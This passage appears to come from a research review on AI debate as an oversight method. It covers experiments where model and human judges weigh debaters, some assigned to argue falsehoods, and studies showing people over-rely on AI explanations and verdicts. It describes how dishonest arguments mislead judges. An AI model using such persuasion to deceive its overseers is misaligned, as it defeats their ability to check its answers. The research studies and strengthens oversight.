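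About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes came from an irrelevant confirmation, in which the judge picked a true claim to check from the dishonest debater that did not settle the question. Suppose the judge in the debate about the blockade asks whether the Compact lost its supply of eastern tin. The checker confirms this, and the judge sides with the debater who claimed it. But the honest debater's case also starts from the loss of tin, since that is why the Compact turned to iron. The judge would have learned more by asking whether iron production overtook earlier bronze production. A judge with one question about the August trial could make the same mistake by asking whether younger patients did better on the drug.

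A judge that weighed the checks properly would not lose accuracy on average, because it could ignore them. Suppose a judge is 98% sure that the honest debater is right, and asks the checker about a claim that is true if the debater is right and false otherwise. The checker denies 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A denial is nine times as likely if the claim is false, so it lowers the odds that the honest debater is right from 49 to 1 to 49 to 9. The judge should still be about 84% sure of the honest debater. In the debates that went wrong, the judges apparently let one or two of the checker's answers outweigh everything else they had read.

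### How far to trust the result

The three debates on each question are not independent tests, but even if each set of three counted as one test, the 70B judge's rise from 1.9% to 8.8% would be hard to explain by chance. The 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance, and its rise to 26.1% with two questions is borderline.

The 70B judge also had little room to improve. It was right 98% of the time, so checking could correct at most 6 verdicts and could spoil 312. That accuracy is strange for a judge who knew nothing about these worlds. The dishonest debaters may have argued badly, or the right answers may have been easy to recognise from their wording. The researcher did not report how the judge did with only the question and the two answers, so the debates may have contributed little. Checking might help more where the judge starts out less certain.

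The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that many checks help. The judge made no errors in 39 debates, but its true error rate could still be as high as 7%. A judge with a 1.9% error rate, which this one had without any checks, would get all 39 right almost half the time.

*Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding application by a collaborator of the researcher, proposes a larger version of the experiment with a better checker, stronger models and debaters that choose the best of several drafts. The collaborator concedes that the wrong denials resulted largely from how the checker worked, and that both failures may be artefacts of the design. So far, the finding comes from one forum post and one family of small or medium-sized models.

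### People with the whole web

A person who does not know a subject may gain little from web access, even when free to look up as many claims as time allows. Rein and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that a search would not give away the answers.

Skilled non-experts could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on each question, on average. They were right 34% of the time, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), while guessing among the four options would score 25%. People who had a doctorate in the subject, or were working towards one, scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed. Someone who guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would need to know 12% of the answers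 to score 34%, and 53% to score 65%.

Judges can have an enormous source to check against and still not know what to look up or how to apply what they find. But the non-experts in GPQA had nobody to point them to a relevant passage or a doubtful step, which is what a debater is supposed to do. Their 34% is therefore a baseline that debate could improve on for judges with web access.

Models have since gone from slightly better than these non-experts to nearly perfect. Researchers usually test them on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert reviewers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. By 1 September 2026, the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because models had nearly solved it. Online workers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity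 Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) still answered Diamond questions correctly only 38.3% of the time individually and 44.3% by majority vote.

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that their debaters knew too little to argue about graduate-level science. The best models now seem to know enough, although some may have seen these public questions in training. An experimenter could therefore give non-experts both web access and a debate, and measure how much the debate adds to searching alone.

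### Which kind of help makes people better fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of different kinds of help. Online workers judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate, and all could do their own research online. Some also had an AI assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which broke the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out short quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. A program made sure the quotations were word for word.

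On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers were most interested in 280 sentences on which the AI often contradicted itself when they ran it repeatedly. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time, so people had something to add. Separate groups saw different parts of the assistant's work, with these results on the 280 sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
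|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% |
| Two such reports, arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but the paper's other numbers fit 67.3%.)

Only the quotations made people significantly more accurate than no help (*p* = 0.023). This was one of nine comparisons, so it is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits the result with the QuALITY stories, where passages from the text helped judges and arguments did not. Search results alone probably added little because people could already search. People benefited when the assistant also picked out the relevant sentences.

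Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning led people to over-rely on it, accepting its answer when it was wrong. With the quotations alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and stayed about the same on those it had misjudged (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. Their overall score implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than the 61.5% people scored on those sentences without help.

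The two opposed reports were a simple debate in which neither side could reply. They did not cause over-reliance, but they also did not help people when the AI's usual verdict was right. People did significantly worse with them than with the quotations alone (*p* = 0.003), although both reports also contained quotations. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides and that people had to read twice as much as in any other condition. Some people may have ignored the reports altogether. The result is stronger evidence against long reports than against debate.

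The researchers also combined AI and human verdicts, using the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people with quotations elsewhere. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same combination when the people had no help. But some of the people with quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, and practice improved accuracy. In a later round, people without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full report, with its verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate.

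### Evidence that people do not read

Other studies also find that it is safer to give people evidence than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an AI's responses. Explanations made them rely more on the AI whether its answer was right or wrong. Links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations.

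In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had taken from documents. Those who saw a few retrieved passages worked faster than those who had the full document and did about as well. Those who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Long answers could make this worse.

People have to read the evidence for it to help. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people opened any of an AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues instead put two documents next to each claim, one click away, and asked 208 people whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research. People rated the documents as the most useful information they had, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when the AI also gave an explanation.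 These findings are mostly about what people used and valued, not how accurate they were.

Letting people search for themselves does not remove the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and told them that it was usually, but not always, right. After researching the answers online, people were more confident in them, even in the wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 had advised them on how to do the research. People who expect an answer to be right tend to look for support for it, and they can usually find some online.

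An opponent could counter this by pointing out what the searcher missed. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had some people read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before questioning the model. These people were more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

Another large study gave its AI assistants no way to search. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deception. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

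The table shows how often a majority vote of three people was right. The middle column covers only the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone.

| Kind of help | Model wrong: without help → with help | All questions: without help → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Divided task (Gemini) | 36.2% → 21.8% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall scores hardly changed, but people caught far fewer of the models' mistakes, and a supervisor needs people mainly to catch those. When Sonnet's favourite answer on a deception task was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, although they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. On a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower when people saw the candidate answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons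 do not establish that the help caused the differences, but Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when people saw the AI's conclusions as well as its evidence.

### Choosing what to check

Checking helps a judge who can make enough checks, can rely on the source, and checks the claim that decides the question. When one of these conditions is poorly met, the others matter more. Suppose a debate contains 12 claims and only one is decisive. A judge who picks claims at random will check the decisive one 8% of the time with one check and 42% of the time with five. If the checker wrongly denies one true claim in ten, five checks on true claims will produce at least one wrong denial 41% of the time. Repeating a check does not help if the checker makes the same mistake again, as a model often will.

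A judge who knows which claim matters needs only one check, and perhaps a second, worded differently, to guard against a mistake. In the complexity proofs, the judge can read so little because Bob says where to look. In the fictional worlds, the judge had to choose its questions alone after the debate and could not ask the debaters which claims their cases depended on. Nobody seems to have tested letting each debater name one claim for the judge to check.

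In the August trial, Bob would cite the overall counts and Alice the result in younger patients. A judge who opened the paper would catch an invented figure, but both of these claims are true, so the judge would still have to decide which one answers the question.

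## Studies with human judges

When two claims are both true, a judge's earlier beliefs partly determine which one seems to settle the question. Someone who already thinks the heart-failure drug works may focus on the result in younger patients, while a doubter may look only at the overall counts. People judged well in the debates with hidden stories, but nobody has strong views about the plot of a story they have never read. Three newer studies asked people for their views before any AI argued with them, so the results can show who changed their minds and in which direction.

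### A hundred pairs of claims

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters argued from memory, and the researchers told the judges not to look anything up.

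Each person first chose between two general claims, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between the two specific statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. The researchers wanted about as many people with true general beliefs as with false ones, and they removed people at random from the larger group when the numbers were uneven. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507, spread over five experiments. (The published group sizes add up to 493.)

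One pair of statements is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. The truthful debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater argues that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

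The rules forced the second debater into this position. Each debater had to base its whole case on the matching general claim, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up agreeing. A debater with a false statement therefore had to defend a sweeping falsehood, which a judge who has heard of Concorde can reject at once. A debater free to choose its own lies would probably pick a smaller falsehood that is harder to notice.

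No outside expert checked the statements, and some are open to dispute. For example, one general claim marked as true is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on whether printed tissue counts as an organ.

### How people's answers changed

In three of the experiments, people answered a question about the same pair of statements before and after a debate. In two of these, they later discussed the question with others, after giving their second answer. The table gives their accuracy and average confidence before any discussion, along with the results for consultancy.

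| What people did | People | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.25% → 48.75% | 57 → 73 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Read a debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% → 63.0% | 56 → 66 |
| Read a debate, before talking to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% → 54.3% | 63 → 71 |

The main result is the debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). The group started 10 points below the consultancy group, which makes a rise easier, because guessing again at random would move its accuracy towards 50%. But random guessers should give up right answers as often as wrong ones. Here, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate switched to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one (11%).

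Consultancy changed more minds, but people who started right switched about as often (18 of 41) as people who started wrong (16 of 39), as one would expect if people tend to believe a consultant. The consultancy group's confidence also rose more than that of any group that read a debate.

The other two groups that read debates improved less, and neither gain was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. A gain of 10 points is therefore a better estimate than 16, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

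The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker. After the exchange, 53 of 92 people (58%) were right in the main debate group and 39 of 80 (49%) in the consultancy group, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate group improved by about 19 points more than the consultancy group, but this difference is of borderline statistical significance. Consultancy was also a weak baseline because the consultant could not choose its own answer.

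In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate carries over, because 58.4% of them answered correctly. But the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the participants may have done no better than guessing.

### Who gained most

In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with a false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with a true one. Neither rise was significant by itself. After three rounds of debate, people who began with a false belief were still below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

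The average gain therefore depends on the share of judges who started with a true belief, which the researchers chose. If nine in ten had, the same changes would have raised accuracy from 57.5% to 67.6%, a gain of 10 points. When half do, the gain is over 16 points. A developer who hires judges will not usually know what share of them hold true beliefs about the questions that matter.

Carro and colleagues found that people's confidence gave some indication of whether their answers were correct. Among people who read debates, accuracy was 61% across all answers and 75% across those with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of answers met that threshold, so a developer using this filter would need about four judgements to keep one.

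### Three judges instead of one

To see whether groups judge better, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read debates on the same pair of statements but had not met or voted as a group. With a simple majority, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (*p* = 0.028 for both). After the debate, weighted voting was correct in two more groups than a simple majority was.

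Arithmetic explains much of the benefit of voting. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. But if the judges are usually wrong, their majority is wrong even more often. In groups where most members started with a false belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% where most started with a true one.

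Letting judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy. Among people who discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by another 5 points. Among people who discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Voting is also easier to organise, since the judges don't have to be available at the same time.

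### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight AI models as well. The table shows their accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | Before | After | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
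| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgements through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. That is true of the average change in accuracy, but it is misleading about who judges better. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell 6 points to 79%, while people's rose 16 points to 58%. A developer who wanted correct verdicts on these questions would do better to use any of the five large models than human judges, and better still to ask Gemini 3 Flash instead of holding a debate before human judges.

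Debate could also add little to what the large models knew, because most of the facts were probably in their training data. It reduced GPT-5.2's wrong answers from 30 to 19 out of 198, a 37% drop, compared with 28% in the main human group. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The human judges, unlike the models, needed to be told about Concorde.

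The three small models were worse for a different reason, their bias towards whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the truthful debater's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, so the bias lowered the models' average accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order, at least in the tests where the researchers had told it what to believe.

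In those tests, each model was told to hold a true or a false general belief, which brought starting accuracy close to 50%, as with the people. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, while the other large models hardly changed on average. But when GPT-5.2 was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after debate. The models were also told to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, but a model that kept the false belief may still have been playing the assigned role. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a model gives up a mistake of its own.

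Using groups of model judges did little to improve accuracy. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no more accurate than three, and forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy only in groups of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different made-up backgrounds, so the experiment does not show which kind of variety helped.

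### Judges with views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have settled opinions. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

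The judges decided whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and judges could question them after each round. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after 448 consultancies and 448 debates.

| Judges' views | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
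| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, debate helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 points. That figure is the gap between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Across both groups, consultants arguing for the wrong answer changed the judge's mind in 71 of the 140 sessions where the judge had started with the right one.

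The order of the experiment and the selection of judges also favour debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Accuracy before the exchange was almost the same in both conditions, so they knew little more about the claims, but careful readers may learn more from any argument. A fairer comparison would have given the same 51 people both consultancies and debates, in random order.

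The researchers gave the debaters outside evidence. For each claim, they collected the top 15 results from Google and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts into longer texts. They also looked for misinformation, so that the debater with the false answer had something to cite. The judges saw only what the debaters wrote and could not open a source, so they could not tell which of two citations came from a reliable website, or whether GPT-4o had added something that was not on the original page. Consultants had the same material, so comparing debate with consultancy cannot show how much the sources contributed.

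Judges in both formats were too confident, but less so after debates. Rahman and colleagues measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. The consultancy judges would have scored better, at 0.25, if they had always said 50%.

### Models that imitate people

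The same study also tested GPT-4o as a judge, giving it a description of each human judge's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19 and asking it to judge as that person. With these personas, GPT-4o was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, it was right in 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

It isn't obvious why a persona would make a model more accurate, especially when half of the personas were sceptics. In the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater, telling models to hold false beliefs made them far less accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' own knowledge.

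The personas also did not bring the model's verdicts on debates closer to those of the human judges. The model agreed with the judges 66.1% of the time with personas and 67.9% without. So a developer could not use such a model to predict how people would judge a debate, even if it judged better than they did.

### Judges who know what the AI thinks

In a debate with assigned sides, the judge does not know which answer the AI would give by itself, but a supervisor often will, because the supervisor is checking that answer. Participants in the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues also knew the AI's answer, which was right on three questions out of four.

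In their first experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question the model but could not search. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a debate without replies.

People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, which would explain why reading them helped when the model was wrong.

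The researchers read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong and the person ended up right. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that a model that lied consistently would leave no contradictions to find.

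The second experiment let people search online. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, and half also received GPT-4's list of points to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

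Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answer, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the spread suggests that seeing the answer made people's scores more alike by lowering the best and raising the worst. A supervisor who wants an independent check may do better to have people investigate before seeing the AI's answer.

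### What a person adds

People can help in two ways, by knowing something the models do not or by making different mistakes.

Human knowledge is becoming less valuable. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and others found that people who talked to a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This approach works only as long as people know things the model doesn't. A cardiologist who had attended a talk on the August trial would know more about it than the models, but most people wouldn't.

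A human judge who makes different mistakes from a model may be more useful. The COVID-19 study's published rates allow a rough estimate of how useful, assuming they all describe the same debates. In 100 debates, people were right in about 70, GPT-4o with personas was right in about 78, and the two agreed in 66. That means both were right in about 57 and both were wrong in about 9, so the person was right in about 13 of the 22 debates that the model got wrong.

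A developer could not get those 13 simply by trusting the person over the model, because the model was right more often when the two disagreed. But when they agreed, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the model alone. They disagreed in a third of cases, and those are the cases that most need a closer look. Comparing two model judges would give a weaker signal if they made the same mistakes, as capable models increasingly do.

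### What a person costs

The researchers spent a good deal of money and effort on recruiting judges. Rahman and colleagues paid $1,973 for the survey that they used to recruit 68 judges, or $29 per judge. Carro and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits, mostly because the recruits failed an attention check or finished too quickly, or because the groups had to be balanced.

The larger drawback of human judges is the time they need. A session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 per question, and each question took about 20 minutes to research. At that rate, 10,000 verdicts would cost $175,000 and take more than 3,300 hours, or three times as much of both with three judges per question. The freelancers' verdicts were no more accurate than GPT-4's own answers, which would have cost almost nothing.

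Paying people more did not remove their bias. The freelancers who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after looking for evidence online.
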